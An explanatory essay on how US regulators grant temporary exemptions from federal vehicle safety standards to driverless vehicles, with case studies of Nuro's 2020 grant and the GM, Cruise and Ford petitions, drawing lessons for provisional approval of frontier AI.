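# Temporary exemptions for novel vehicles and what they teach about provisional approval of frontier AI

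## How US law lets a vehicle on the road that does not meet the safety standards

In the United States, every new road vehicle must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, writes and enforces these rules for equipment and performance. A manufacturer may not sell a vehicle that violates a standard, but it can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption, which lets it build a limited number of such vehicles for a limited time, on conditions the agency chooses. Congress created the exemption power in 1968, two years after it passed the Safety Act, the law that underlies the standards. Over the past decade, companies that build driverless vehicles have sought exemptions because their designs often leave out equipment that the standards require.

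Much of the equipment the standards require is there for a driver. NHTSA acknowledged in 2018 that the existing standards date from a time when every vehicle had one. FMVSS No. 135, for instance, requires a brake pedal. The robotaxi company Zoox built a car without one because no human would drive it, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), which exempted a small delivery vehicle with no seats, explains the purposes of other requirements. Mirrors help a human driver see what is around the vehicle. Windshield glass protects the people inside and keeps the driver's view clear. The backup camera's image has to disappear soon after the driver shifts out of reverse, so that it does not distract them. A vehicle that perceives the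 road through cameras and sensors and carries nobody gets no safety benefit from any of these.

NHTSA has begun to rewrite the standards that are a problem for driverless vehicles. Between March and June 2026 it proposed changes to the rules on gear displays, defrosters, wipers, tire placards and brakes, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). For example, the tire placard has to go on the "driver's side", but a vehicle without a driver has no such side. Until these changes become final, a company with a noncompliant design needs an exemption.

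The standards also have a long-standing gap, because none of them covers how well an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human, drives. NHTSA pointed out in 2020 that a manufacturer may add any feature to a vehicle that conforms to the standards and has no defect posing an unreasonable risk, and an ADS is such a feature. A company can therefore fit an ADS to an ordinary car without asking NHTSA, but it has to apply for an exemption if it removes a pedal that the standards require.

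### Certification without approval

Most vehicles reach the market without prior permission. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle complies, fixes a permanent label to it saying so, and sells it. The regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. Federal law bars a company from issuing the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. NHTSA has kept to this approach for decades. In November 1971, a maker of wrecker bodies in Chattanooga wrote to the agency about the lack of any record that it had approved the position of his clearance lamps. NHTSA replied that it does not "approve" vehicles or equipment, and that conformance was the manufacturer's responsibility.

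The standards set a minimum level of performance and include test procedures. As NHTSA (2020) explained, those procedures govern the agency's own compliance tests. A manufacturer need not design its vehicle so that someone could run the tests on it, which matters for a car with no pedal for a test driver to press.

Section 30112 of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars anyone from manufacturing for sale, selling, importing or introducing into interstate commerce a new vehicle that lacks a certificate or fails an applicable standard. The ban does not cover vehicles at least 25 years old or vehicles for export. Since December 2015, it has also excluded vehicles that a manufacturer puts on the road solely for testing and promises not to sell, but only if that manufacturer had already distributed certified vehicles in the United States before Congress added the exception. A start-up founded later to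 build robotaxis therefore cannot use this exception.

A vehicle can meet every standard and still be dangerous, so NHTSA has separate powers over defects. It can investigate and order a manufacturer to give notice of a safety defect. In a recall, the manufacturer notifies owners and fixes the defect. Since 2012, it has also been illegal to sell a new vehicle with a defect under such notice. An exemption does not remove these powers, and NHTSA kept its full investigative and enforcement authority over Nuro's exempted vehicles.

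NHTSA gets much of its information about automated vehicles from a 2021 standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes. Between June and December 2025 it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS. By its count, reports under the order and follow-up with companies, which also covered driver-assistance systems, contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. These figures come without mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them, but they do show that reporting after release leads to repairs.

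### The two findings behind an exemption

NHTSA can exempt vehicles from the safety standards under section 30113 of the U.S. Code, *General exemptions*. The agency calls this a "general exemption", though "commercial exemption" describes it better, since it lets a company sell the vehicles or run them for money. Before granting one, NHTSA must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Safety Act, and that the case fits at least one of four bases.

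| Basis | What NHTSA must find | Limit on numbers | Longest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply | The manufacturer made no more than 10,000 vehicles in its most recent year of production; no cap on exempted vehicles | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would ease the development or field evaluation of a new feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles sold in the US in any 12 months | 2 years |
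| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would ease the development or field evaluation of such a vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety | 2,500 vehicles sold in the US in any 12 months | 2 years |
| Equivalent overall safety | Compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle at least as safe overall as nonexempt vehicles | 2,500 vehicles sold in the US in any 12 months | 2 years |

The public-interest finding is the loosest requirement. NHTSA interprets it as allowing the agency to weigh the safety of the whole transportation system, technological innovation, consumer benefits and environmental effects. The four bases for exemption are tighter, and they require different levels of safety. NHTSA compares a new safety feature with the standard it replaces. For equivalent overall safety, the agency considers the entire vehicle, so an applicant can offset a shortfall on one standard with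 protection that no standard requires. The low-emission basis is less strict than either because it allows some loss of safety, as long as the loss is not unreasonable. An electric delivery van can qualify on this basis for reasons unrelated to who is driving.

The hardship basis is a concession to small manufacturers that are working toward compliance, and the law limits the size of eligible companies rather than the number of exempted vehicles. Applications for vehicles with an ADS have typically relied on one or more of the other three bases.

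All these figures are current. The U.S. Code as printed in April 2026 lists no amendment to section 30113 since 1998, and NHTSA was still applying the same limits at the end of July. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, which the agency put out for comment that month, misstates one limit at one point, describing the hardship basis as open to manufacturers of "fewer than 10,000" vehicles. The statutory limit is "not more than 10,000", so a company that made exactly 10,000 is eligible.

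Congress capped the number of exempt vehicles "to be sold", but a robotaxi company typically sells none, because it keeps its fleet and charges for rides. NHTSA interprets "sold" to include vehicles that a company leases out or operates on public roads for commercial purposes. This reading lets robotaxi companies use the equivalent-safety basis, which is available only when compliance would prevent a sale. It also means that every vehicle in a company's paid fleet counts towards the cap, whose size has long been disputed. A full two-year exemption allows at most 5,000 vehicles.

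### From application to expiry

NHTSA carries out the statute through a regulation, Part 555, which dates from 1973. The current text is *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An application must identify the company, the standards it wants to be exempt from, how long it wants the exemption to last and the basis it relies on, and must explain why the exemption would serve the public interest. False statements carry civil and criminal penalties. Applicants had to send three copies to Washington until the end of July 2026, but now file electronically.

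The rest of the application depends on the basis for the exemption. A company claiming hardship must supply balance sheets and income statements for three years, a projection of its finances if NHTSA refuses, and the itemised cost of complying at once or after one, two or three years. It must also describe its attempts to comply and give a date by which it will either comply or stop production.

A company claiming equivalent overall safety must explain how its vehicle differs from a conforming one. It must submit the results of any tests showing how far the vehicle falls short of the standard, and of any tests showing that the vehicle is safer overall. It must also list the protective features that go beyond what the standards require, and state whether it intends to comply when the exemption ends. Under the regulation, a company with an exemption for a new safety feature can then conform,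 apply again, or petition NHTSA to change the standard, in which case the exemption serves as a trial run for a new rule.

NHTSA suggests that companies provide much more information for vehicles with an ADS. This includes the operational design domain (the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system can work) and what the vehicle does when it leaves that domain. NHTSA also asks how much the company has tested the system, and for a list of all incidents that caused death or injury, plus any in the past five years that damaged property on public roads. It suggests including the safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use), the thresholds the company uses to judge whether the system is acceptable, and any third-party assessments. The list also covers the procedure for software updates, the ratio of remote assistants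 to vehicles, and any circumstances in which the system may let the vehicle break traffic law.

This extra material is not compulsory, because the guidance does not have the force of law and Part 555 does not mention automated driving. But NHTSA needs evidence for its public-interest finding, and an applicant who sends only the minimum can expect further questions. No standard covers the quality of the driving software, but in practice NHTSA considers it when making the public-interest finding and setting the conditions of a grant. The company can also raise it in its own argument about overall safety.

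Companies regard much of the information in their applications as secret, and may ask NHTSA to withhold specified parts as confidential business information if they certify their reasons. The agency then puts a redacted version in the public docket and keeps the redacted parts confidential unless it later decides otherwise. Zoox requested this for parts of its application, its appendices and its answers to NHTSA's questions. People may therefore be commenting on a safety argument without having seen all the evidence for it.

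Next, NHTSA publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Until the end of 2018, it first had to decide that the application was complete, but it dropped that step to save time. The notice now either invites comment or announces that an invitation will follow once the applicant has supplied more information. Zoox took the second, slower route. It applied in August 2025, and NHTSA acknowledged the application in September, asked questions, and opened a 30-day comment period in March 2026. The docket received 120 comments. NHTSA holds no formal hearing at any stage, but any interested person may ask in writing to discuss an application informally with an official.

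NHTSA then grants or denies the exemption. The statute requires it to publish its reasons for a grant, and Part 555 requires the same for a denial. A company that is denied may come back with new information or arguments. Neither the statute nor Part 555 sets a deadline for the decision. Congress did set one for a related program that exempts small makers of replica classic cars, where a company's registration counts as approved if NHTSA has not acted within 90 days, or 120 if the filing was incomplete. Under section 30113, the ban on sale stays in force until the agency decides. When it announced changes in June 2025, NHTSA conceded that critics were right to complain that the process took years.

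The main change concerns terms, the conditions that NHTSA attaches to an exemption. The statute leaves these almost entirely to the agency's judgment. In the past, NHTSA imposed terms infrequently, and when it did, it wrote a single fixed set for the whole life of the vehicles. Fixed terms suited a car with an unusual bumper, but an automated driving system (ADS) changes with every software release, and a service that starts at low speed in one neighbourhood may cover a city two years later. Officials had to anticipate these changes before granting an exemption, and the terms could still go out of date.

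Under the new approach, the grant itself contains one permanent condition, that the vehicles remain under NHTSA's operational oversight. The detailed terms go into a separate letter called an Operational Authorization. NHTSA issues the first letter with the grant and bases its limits on what the system can do at that point. The company can start building and deploying immediately within those limits. If the company later asks for more locations or new capabilities, NHTSA can issue a revised letter. NHTSA can also change the terms when safety problems appear. Each letter goes into the public docket. The exemption that NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox on 31 July 2026 follows this model.

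I would be easy to read "two-year exemption" as two years on the road, and that is wrong.

The time limit applies to production, so vehicles that a company builds within the period may stay in service afterwards, though they remain subject to the exemption's terms for as long as they are in service. The period normally starts when the grant appears in the Federal Register, but an interim rule of July 2026 also lets NHTSA cover vehicles built before then.

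Each exempted vehicle carries a permanent label that lists, by number and title, the standards it does not meet. The manufacturer must send NHTSA a sample of the label within 30 days of learning that the exemption was granted, and must attach a similar statement to the windshield or a side window. NHTSA may also require written notice to the dealer and the first buyer.

To renew an exemption, a company must file a new application, including a count of the vehicles sold so far, and go through the same procedure again. The statute sets no limit on the number of renewals. Under the eCFR text, if the company files a proper application at least 60 days before the exemption ends, the old exemption stays in force until NHTSA decides. Delay therefore hurts a first-time applicant, but a company that already holds an exemption can keep using it beyond the two-year limit while it waits.

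NHTSA can also end or modify an exemption early if the exemption no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act, or if the company obtained it with false or misleading information. Any interested person may petition NHTSA to do so. Part 555 does not make breach of the terms a separate ground, but NHTSA stated in Nuro's grant that a violation could lead to termination.

### Demonstration exemptions

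A second, much lighter route covers vehicles that are not in commercial service. Under section 30114, NHTSA may exempt a vehicle for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show or display. The applicant need not meet any of the four bases, no public comment is required, and the 2,500-vehicle cap does not apply. The agency questions the applicant and then sets its terms in a letter. From 2016 through 2025, NHTSA exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles under this section, for over 360 projects in 31 states. Until April 2025 it offered the route only for imports, which put companies that built their vehicles in the United States at a disadvantage.

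### The comparison with frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, at or near the most capable level of its time. AI developers released frontier models before governments had settled standards for how safe such a model must be or how to test it. Driverless vehicles also came into use before regulators had set standards for them. NHTSA began the process of writing performance requirements for automated driving only in March 2026, when robotaxis were already carrying passengers. In both fields, a regulator has to decide what to permit in the meantime, in what quantity and on what conditions. For vehicle exemptions, officials have had to make those decisions in public and give their reasons.

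## Nuro's delivery vehicle, 2020: an exemption for a vehicle with no occupants

In February 2020, NHTSA granted its first commercial exemption for a vehicle with an automated driving system. It went to Nuro, a California start-up that wanted to deliver groceries in small electric vehicles with nobody inside. No other company had obtained one by January 2025, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025). Nuro asked to leave off equipment meant for a human driver. NHTSA decided that this request did not oblige it to judge how well the computer drove, but it attached terms that required Nuro to report on the driving for as long as the vehicles lasted.

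### A vehicle that mostly needed no permission

Nuro called the vehicle the R2X during its pilot phase, and later the R2. Nuro's *Petition for Exemption from Certain Provisions of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard* (2018) describes the R2X as a four-wheeled, battery-powered vehicle with a top speed of 25 mph and an empty weight of about 2,500 pounds. It had two cargo compartments and no seats, steering wheel or pedals. Twelve cameras, radar and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected pulses of light, gave the ADS a view in every direction. Remote operators monitored the vehicles over cellular links and could take over the driving. If a sensor failed, the vehicle could still pull over along a path it had calculated beforehand. Nuro gave the front a plate that looked like a windshield, so people could tell which way the vehicle was facing, and added a sound generator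 that imitated a combustion engine.

The R2X was small and slow enough to count as a low-speed vehicle, a class NHTSA created in 1998 for golf carts and similar vehicles that had begun to appear on public roads. A low-speed vehicle has four wheels, a top speed between 20 and 25 mph, and a loaded weight rating under 3,000 pounds. An ordinary car has to meet a long list of standards, but at the time of the grant a low-speed vehicle had to meet only one, FMVSS No. 500. That standard requires lamps, reflectors, a parking brake, mirrors, a windshield, a backup camera, an identification number, and a seat belt at every seat, but not a steering wheel or pedals.

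The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state officials, thought Nuro should have to seek an exemption from the seat-belt rule too. It worried that companies would otherwise decide for themselves which standards applied to them. NHTSA replied that the rule covers each seat a vehicle has, so it doesn't require belts in a vehicle without seats.

The R2X's two most unusual features, carrying no occupants and driving itself, were therefore legal without an exemption. Nuro showed this while its application was pending. In December 2018, within two months of applying, it began delivering groceries for a Kroger store in Scottsdale, Arizona, with the R1. This was a very similar driverless vehicle, but it had mirrors and a proper windshield, and Nuro had done the certification itself.

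### Mirrors, glass and a camera image

That left three requirements the R2X did not meet. NHTSA accepted that none of them serves a purpose in a vehicle with no driver or passengers. Nuro also argued that each would make the R2X more dangerous.

Exterior mirrors stick out, so they can hit a pedestrian or cyclist whom the vehicle's body would have missed. NHTSA agreed, but called the benefit of removing them incremental. It noted that its mirror standard for other vehicles already forbids sharp edges, implicitly acknowledging that mirrors sometimes strike people.

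Nuro argued against a windshield because certified glass is heavy and rigid and needs sturdy pillars at the front corners to hold it. Without the glass, Nuro said, it could build a front end that crumples when the vehicle hits a person. NHTSA gave Nuro no credit for the crumple zone because the company had supplied no data showing that it worked.

The third requirement limits how long the backup camera's image may stay on after the vehicle stops reversing. The manufacturer can set the cut-off at 10 mph of forward speed, 10 metres of travel or 10 seconds. The R2X used its rear cameras while driving forward, so Nuro argued that cutting the image would remove part of the vehicle's view. Nuro also asked for an exemption from a second camera rule, on "deactivation", which it misread as setting out when the image must go off, rather than when it may. NHTSA dismissed this second request as moot.

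NHTSA also waived some steps in its camera test that call for a fuel tank, a driver's seat, a steering wheel and a driver's door. Nuro proposed using a full battery, the remote operator's seat, wheels pointing straight ahead and the cargo doors instead. The camera still had to show the required area at the required size within the required time. Nuro had asked for this waiver only because NHTSA had implied, in a 2016 letter to Google, that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle that the agency had no way to test. In the Nuro grant, the agency admitted that the letter had departed from its long-standing position without explanation.

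### The compliant twin

To judge whether the exemption would lower safety, NHTSA compared the R2X with a hypothetical compliant version of the same vehicle. That version would have the same design and ADS and would also carry no occupants, but it would have mirrors, certified glass and a camera image that switched off on time. The R1 showed that such a vehicle could be built.

The agency listed the differences between the two vehicles and identified the safety purpose of each item the R2X lacked. It then checked whether that purpose applied to a vehicle with no driver or passengers, and whether leaving the item off created a new danger. It found that none of the three changes reduced safety, and concluded that the exempt R2X was at least as safe as the compliant version.

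The ADS did not affect this comparison, because both vehicles had it. If the software is slow to detect cyclists, that is true of both the exempt vehicle and its twin, and the difference between them is still some mirrors, a sheet of glass and a camera setting.

NHTSA partly assumed what the compliant twin would include. Nuro said in its petition that its compliant prototype, the R1, predated the backup-camera rule and so did not have to meet it. NHTSA understood from Nuro's later comments that the R1 did have a compliant camera, and reasoned that the law would require one on any compliant R2X.

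NHTSA needed only one safety finding to grant Nuro's exemption on two of the four statutory bases. Nuro had applied on the low-emission basis. AAMVA and the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that leaving off mirrors has nothing to do with an electric motor. NHTSA answered that the statute requires a low-emission vehicle but no link between its motor and the exemption, a reading it had already applied in granting exemptions to Toyota and Greenkraft. Advocates also worried that this basis allows some loss of safety, but NHTSA found no loss, so it could also grant the exemption on the equivalent-safety basis. It did not use the basis for new safety features, which would have limited it to comparing the R2X with an individual standard, and FMVSS No. 500 does not cover driving ability or pedestrian protection.

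The equivalent-safety basis also requires that compliance would prevent the company from selling the vehicle. Compliance had not kept Nuro off the road, since its R1 was already delivering groceries. NHTSA treated the condition as met because a compliant vehicle would not be the R2X as Nuro had designed it. On that reading, almost any noncompliant design would satisfy the condition.

The agency still had to find that the exemption served the public interest. It relied on the fairly low risk of testing an ADS in a light, slow vehicle with nobody inside, and on what it expected to learn from Nuro's reports.

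### Whether the driving should have counted

The Center for Auto Safety (2019), a consumer group, asked NHTSA to refuse the exemption. It argued that the standards have an "implicit human operator bias" because they require equipment and assume that a competent person will use it. A driver who sees an ambulance in the mirror pulls over, and one who sees a car swerving behind becomes more alert or gets out of its way. A company that wants to remove the mirror should have to show that its software responds at least as well as a person would. The group wanted statistically significant evidence that the R2X was as safe as a comparable vehicle with a human driver in the same traffic.

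Nuro's petition fell far short of this. The Center for Auto Safety complained that the petition did not define "safe", set no baseline, offered no measure of progress and gave no criteria for removing safety drivers. NHTSA had noticed similar gaps when it opened the petition for comment in March 2019. In its notice, *Nuro, Inc.; Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption for an Electric Vehicle*, the agency wrote that Nuro had not disclosed how many miles it had tested or in what conditions, how it measured the safety of the ADS, or, except in general terms, how the system made decisions. It asked the public 39 questions, many about these matters.

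The petition's one calculation about driving concerned crashes in which a vehicle backs over someone. NHTSA had once estimated that a wide-angle backup camera could prevent 24 to 33 percent of these crashes, because drivers often fail to look at the screen or to react. Nuro applied the same formula to the R2X and got 100 percent. To show that its software always reacts, Nuro had randomly picked 12 scenes with a pedestrian from two months of its vehicles' records and replayed them in simulation. The software avoided a crash in all 12. Nuro noted that many of the studies behind NHTSA's own estimate were no larger. But 12 scenes are far too few to support the claim, because a system that failed one time in ten would still avoid a crash in all 12 more than a quarter of the time.

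NHTSA did not rely on this calculation, because it held that the ability of the ADS was not relevant to the safety finding. It said the Center for Auto Safety had cited no legal basis for reading into an equipment standard a duty to react in a certain way. The statute calls for a judgment of relative safety and sets no absolute level that an exempted vehicle must reach. Securing America's Future Energy, an advocacy group, and the vehicle maker Local Motors had argued much the same. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety made a narrower objection, that NHTSA should check whether the R2X brakes because the purpose of a backup camera is to get the driver to brake. NHTSA replied that the standard only requires the vehicle to give the driver the information, and that writing a braking requirement for an ADS would take research that was not feasible for an exemption covering a limited number of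 vehicles. If the R2X failed to brake for things in its way, the agency could use its power over defects.

NHTSA had the stronger practical argument. If it had refused the exemption, Nuro would have had to put mirrors and glass back on the vehicle, but the same software would still have driven the same streets. The Center for Auto Safety was in effect asking NHTSA to use an exemption to make up for a missing standard, and to do so for only one company.

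The legal question is less clear than NHTSA made it sound. The low-emission basis concerns the safety of "that vehicle", which fits comparing the vehicle with its twin. But the equivalent-safety basis compares the exempted vehicle with "nonexempt vehicles" in general, which could easily mean the ordinary human-driven vehicles on the road. NHTSA chose the twin partly because it made the analysis simpler and more concrete.

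Whichever reading is right, NHTSA's finding is much weaker than it sounds. The R2X would have been "at least as safe as a compliant version" however well or badly its ADS drove. The agency's only conclusion about the ADS's driving was that Nuro's record of road testing gave no basis to think the system posed an unreasonable risk.

The method also depended on the R2X being a low-speed vehicle. FMVSS No. 500 never required a steering wheel or a brake pedal, so the exemption did not remove anyone's means of controlling the vehicle. NHTSA acknowledged that the ADS's ability might matter if a company sought exemptions from many more requirements, and in its 2026 guidance it asks applicants for evidence about that ability.

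The Center for Auto Safety also objected that NHTSA had stopped checking whether applications were complete without consulting the public. The group feared that people would comment on an incomplete petition while the company supplied the important material later, in private. NHTSA met Nuro in April 2019 and held two calls with it that summer. The agency said that it had learned nothing relevant to its decision from these discussions, and that it had based the grant entirely on the public petition and comments.

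### The terms

NHTSA had warned in its 2019 notice that once it exempts a vehicle, it can influence how the company uses it only through the terms it has set or its enforcement powers. NHTSA took the view that the terms need not relate to the findings behind the grant. So the terms dealt mainly with the ADS, even though it was no longer part of the safety analysis. The agency adapted many of the terms from conditions it already imposed on imported demonstration vehicles.

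Nuro had to notify NHTSA within 24 hours of any crash in which the R2X was moving or another motor vehicle struck it, regardless of the amount of damage. Within seven days of that notice, it had to send the kind of data that an ordinary car's event recorder stores, such as the change in speed on impact and the vehicle's speed and braking in the five seconds before the crash.

Event recorders do not show what an ADS perceived, so NHTSA also required a detailed timeline of the 30 seconds before the crash. It had to include the readings from every sensor, the objects the ADS had detected and how it had classified them, and its commands to the brakes, throttle and steering. If a remote operator had taken over before the crash, Nuro had to produce the same timeline for the 30 seconds before the takeover, and report what the operator did and any technical trouble, such as a delayed signal. This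 stops a company from handing control to a human at the last moment and reporting only on the human. NHTSA could also ask for anything else it considered relevant to the cause of the crash or of an injury.

**Regular reports.** Every 90 days, Nuro had to send NHTSA a report covering:

- miles driven by the ADS and by remote operators, with heat maps of where the vehicles travelled
- material changes to the ADS software or the operational design domain
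- incidents in which an R2X broke a state or local traffic law
- any acceleration of at least 0.7 g (about the force of hard emergency braking) that lasted 150 milliseconds or more, and any unexpected interaction with a person or object that fell short of a crash
- attempts by police or other safety officials to interact with a vehicle, for instance to pull it over
- each time a vehicle pulled itself over as a precaution or a remote operator took control, with the cause

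For events in the last group, Nuro had to describe any malfunction and how it had responded. If a situation had been too complex for the vehicle, the company had to describe the ADS's decisions step by step, including any difficulty detecting or classifying objects. Nuro's staff also had to be available to meet with the agency every quarter.

Nuro needed a written plan for responding to cyberattacks. If it learned of a cybersecurity incident that could affect safety, it had to halt every R2X immediately and tell NHTSA within 24 hours. It could restart the fleet only after it had explained its fix and NHTSA had approved.

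Nuro had to be able to issue a "stop order" that would bring all its vehicles to a safe halt as quickly as possible if either it or NHTSA found an unreasonable or unforeseen risk. It had to keep ownership and operational control of every R2X for the life of the vehicle. It also had to obey state and local law, coordinate its deployments with local authorities where their laws required it, and run a hotline or something similar where the public and its employees could report safety concerns.

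All these duties lasted for the vehicles' useful life because, as NHTSA had explained in 2019, a vehicle built under a two-year exemption will do most of its driving after the exemption expires.

The terms required Nuro to report extensively but imposed few other requirements. They set no maximum crash rate. A cybersecurity incident automatically halted the fleet, but a crash did not, however serious. Nuro could change its driving software without NHTSA's approval and describe the change in its next report, up to 90 days later. The Center for Auto Safety had wanted experts to vet any change to the operational design domain and the authorities to approve it. In its 2019 notice, NHTSA had also raised the idea of tight limits that it would relax as a vehicle built up a safe record, but the grant did not include them. NHTSA returned to that idea in 2026 with the Operational Authorization.

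NHTSA also said it had no legal basis to impose an additional safety standard as a term of the exemption. The Center for Auto Safety wanted a release handle inside the cargo compartments, in case a child climbed in. Such handles are required in car trunks but not in low-speed vehicles, and NHTSA only encouraged Nuro to consider adding one.

### The argument over reporting

Nuro did not object to reporting, but it proposed to report only a small subset of crashes, or only matters connected with the features it was leaving off. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, wanted even less reporting. It argued that the exemption was limited and that NHTSA could learn about the ADS from the voluntary safety self-assessments that developers publish. It said any mandatory reports should cover only the exempted requirements and end after two years.

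There is some logic in this, because if the ADS is irrelevant to the exemption, the exemption arguably shouldn't require reports on it. But reports confined to the missing features would have been close to useless, since NHTSA had just found that those features did nothing on a vehicle like the R2X.

Local Motors, by contrast, suggested reports on near misses, route hazards and times when the ADS disengaged. AAMVA and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety argued that the duty to report should last as long as the vehicles, because software updates could change how they behaved long after the exemption expired.

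NHTSA rejected the narrow version. It said that limiting the reports would weaken its oversight of the R2X and its ability to learn from Nuro's experience, and it had counted that learning among the public benefits of the grant. It also noted that the self-assessments are voluntary, so it cannot compel a company to submit one, and that they are meant to inform the public, not to serve as a regulatory tool.

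Some lawyers found the result odd. Open Road Law Blog's *Nuro, NHTSA and the New Autonomous Vehicle Exemption Rules* (2020) noted that NHTSA gave the R2X reporting duties that the R1 did not have, even though it had found that the R2X might be safer. Both vehicles used the same driving software, and Nuro could have avoided all the exemption's terms by fitting the R2X with mirrors and a windshield.

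That is a fair criticism of the law, but not of NHTSA. The agency had no general rule requiring such reports in 2020, so it used the exemption to require them. The standing order of 2021 closed part of the gap, because it applies to vehicles with or without an exemption.

### What became of the R2X

NHTSA (2020) announced the grant on 6 February, less than 16 months after Nuro applied. Nuro's president, Dave Ferguson, wrote that it showed how an exemption "can mean more safety", as quoted in FreightWaves' *U.S. DOT green lights Nuro with first ever autonomous vehicle exemption*. Ferguson's claim was a little stronger than NHTSA's finding of no loss of safety and perhaps a small gain. Nuro planned to add the R2 to the self-driving Toyota Priuses it was running in Houston. It retired the R1 in 2020, according to the investment analysts Contrary Research. If so, there was little chance to compare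 the two vehicles on the road and check NHTSA's judgment of them.

Neither Nuro nor NHTSA appears to have published how many of the permitted 5,000 vehicles the company built. Nuro said in 2018 that its first pilot would involve only a few. It redacted the planned number from the public copy of its petition, and NHTSA left that number out of its notice at the company's request.

The reports have not been made public either. Nuro had to submit them to NHTSA's compliance office, but no term of the exemption required anyone to publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot use the exemption's records to check how far the R2X drove or how often remote operators had to step in. They also cannot easily tell whether the reports helped NHTSA write better rules, which was part of its reason for granting the exemption. The agency did not start work on performance requirements for automated driving until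 six years later.

Nuro's permission to build exempted vehicles ran out on 10 February 2022, and there is no public sign that it applied to renew it. In its petition, Nuro had not promised to comply with the standard afterwards, but had said it would be working on a new model by then. At the beginning of 2022 it announced a successor with an external airbag and room for 500 pounds of cargo, according to a Robot Report article about Nuro's layoffs later that year. The new vehicle could reach 45 mph, which was too fast for a low-speed vehicle, so Nuro could not have reused its successful argument for the R2X, which had one short standard to satisfy and departed from it in three small ways.

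Nuro's driverless service continued for a while. Electrek reported that Nuro expanded its operating area in Palo Alto, Mountain View and Houston, on roads where its vehicles drove at up to 35 mph, faster than the R2X could go. In September 2024, according to the press list accompanying Nuro's *Meet Our Fleet* (2023), the company switched from delivery vehicles to licensing its driving software. WardsAuto reported that it had stopped building vehicles and running fleets, and had scrapped a 2022 agreement with the Chinese manufacturer BYD to mass-produce the successor.

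Nuro now intends its software for robotaxis. The research firm Sacra describes a plan with Uber and the car maker Lucid for more than 20,000 vehicles, with the first commercial service due in late 2026. If those cars keep their pedals, mirrors and windshields, the software will not need an exemption to drive them.

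## The GM, Cruise and Ford petitions: applications that ended without an exemption

Nuro waited about 16 months for its exemption. General Motors had applied nine months before Nuro and never got a decision. Ford applied in 2021, and GM applied again in 2022 with a different vehicle, but NHTSA did not decide those petitions either.

| Vehicle | Company applied | NHTSA invited comments | How it ended | Time without a decision |
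|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM's Cruise AV | January 2018 | 19 March 2019 | GM withdrew the petition in late 2020 | Almost 3 years |
| Ford's automated vehicle | 28 July 2021 | 21 July 2022 | Ford withdrew the petition on 13 February 2023 | 18 months |
| GM's Cruise Origin | 17 February 2022 | 21 July 2022 | GM shelved the vehicle on 23 July 2024 | 29 months |

### What the companies asked for

The Cruise AV was a Chevrolet Bolt electric car without a steering wheel, pedals or gear selector. GM planned to run it as a taxi through Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2019) lists 16 standards that the car would not fully meet. Some were easy to dismiss, such as the two that protect a driver's chest and face from the steering column. Others covered brakes, stability control and airbags.

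GM disliked the word "exemption", saying it would achieve the purpose of every standard by other means. For instance, low tyre pressure would trigger a signal to the automated driving system and to GM instead of a warning light on the dashboard. For crash tests, GM would position the dummy in the left front seat the way the standard specifies for the right.

Ford's vehicle was closer to a normal car. NHTSA's 2022 notice on the petition describes a hybrid for ride-hailing and deliveries that had two modes. In one, a trained operator could drive it with unconventional controls, and Ford said it would meet every standard. In the automated mode, the controls and most of the displays were unavailable, so the vehicle did not comply with seven standards. Ford argued that leaving the controls active would be dangerous because a passenger could, for example, change the headlights while the automated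 driving system was driving.

The Origin was a box-shaped shuttle with sliding doors and two rows of seats facing each other. It had no driving controls and weighed 3,084 kg empty, more than two and a half times as much as Nuro's R2X. GM's petition listed nine standards, but NHTSA's *General Motors* (2022) listed six. The agency had changed its rules on occupant protection in March 2022, six weeks after GM applied, so GM no longer needed the other three exemptions.

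### Why Nuro's argument did not carry over

Nuro's vehicle was slow, carried no people, and departed from one short standard, so NHTSA could compare it with an otherwise identical vehicle that met the standard, without considering the quality of the software.

That was much harder to do for a passenger car without a brake pedal. The brake standard relies on someone pressing the pedal at the right moment, so removing it leaves braking entirely to the ADS. NHTSA described GM's as the first petition that would require it to compare a vehicle driven by an ADS with one driven by a human. It asked the public how to do this, including whether it should check that the ADS steers and brakes as well as an average driver, what method it should use, and whether computer simulation would be good enough. The notice had 28 numbered questions, many about what would count as proof.

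GM had not supplied much proof. It promised to test the brakes and stability control on versions of the car fitted with pedals and a steering wheel, but the petition included no results, and NHTSA presumed that GM had not yet run the tests. The agency warned that a lack of real-world data could lead to long delays or a refusal. GM could have gathered some of that data without an exemption because, as an established manufacturer, it could test noncompliant cars on public roads as long as it did not carry members of the public during the tests.

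Even good test results would have left another problem. GM planned to start in daylight and fair weather, at low speed, on streets with one lane in each direction, and then add higher speeds, rain and snow. NHTSA pointed out that a good record in the first two years might not predict the record afterwards, when the cars would be driving in harder conditions. I don't think more data from the easier conditions would solve this, since each new set of conditions needs its own evidence.

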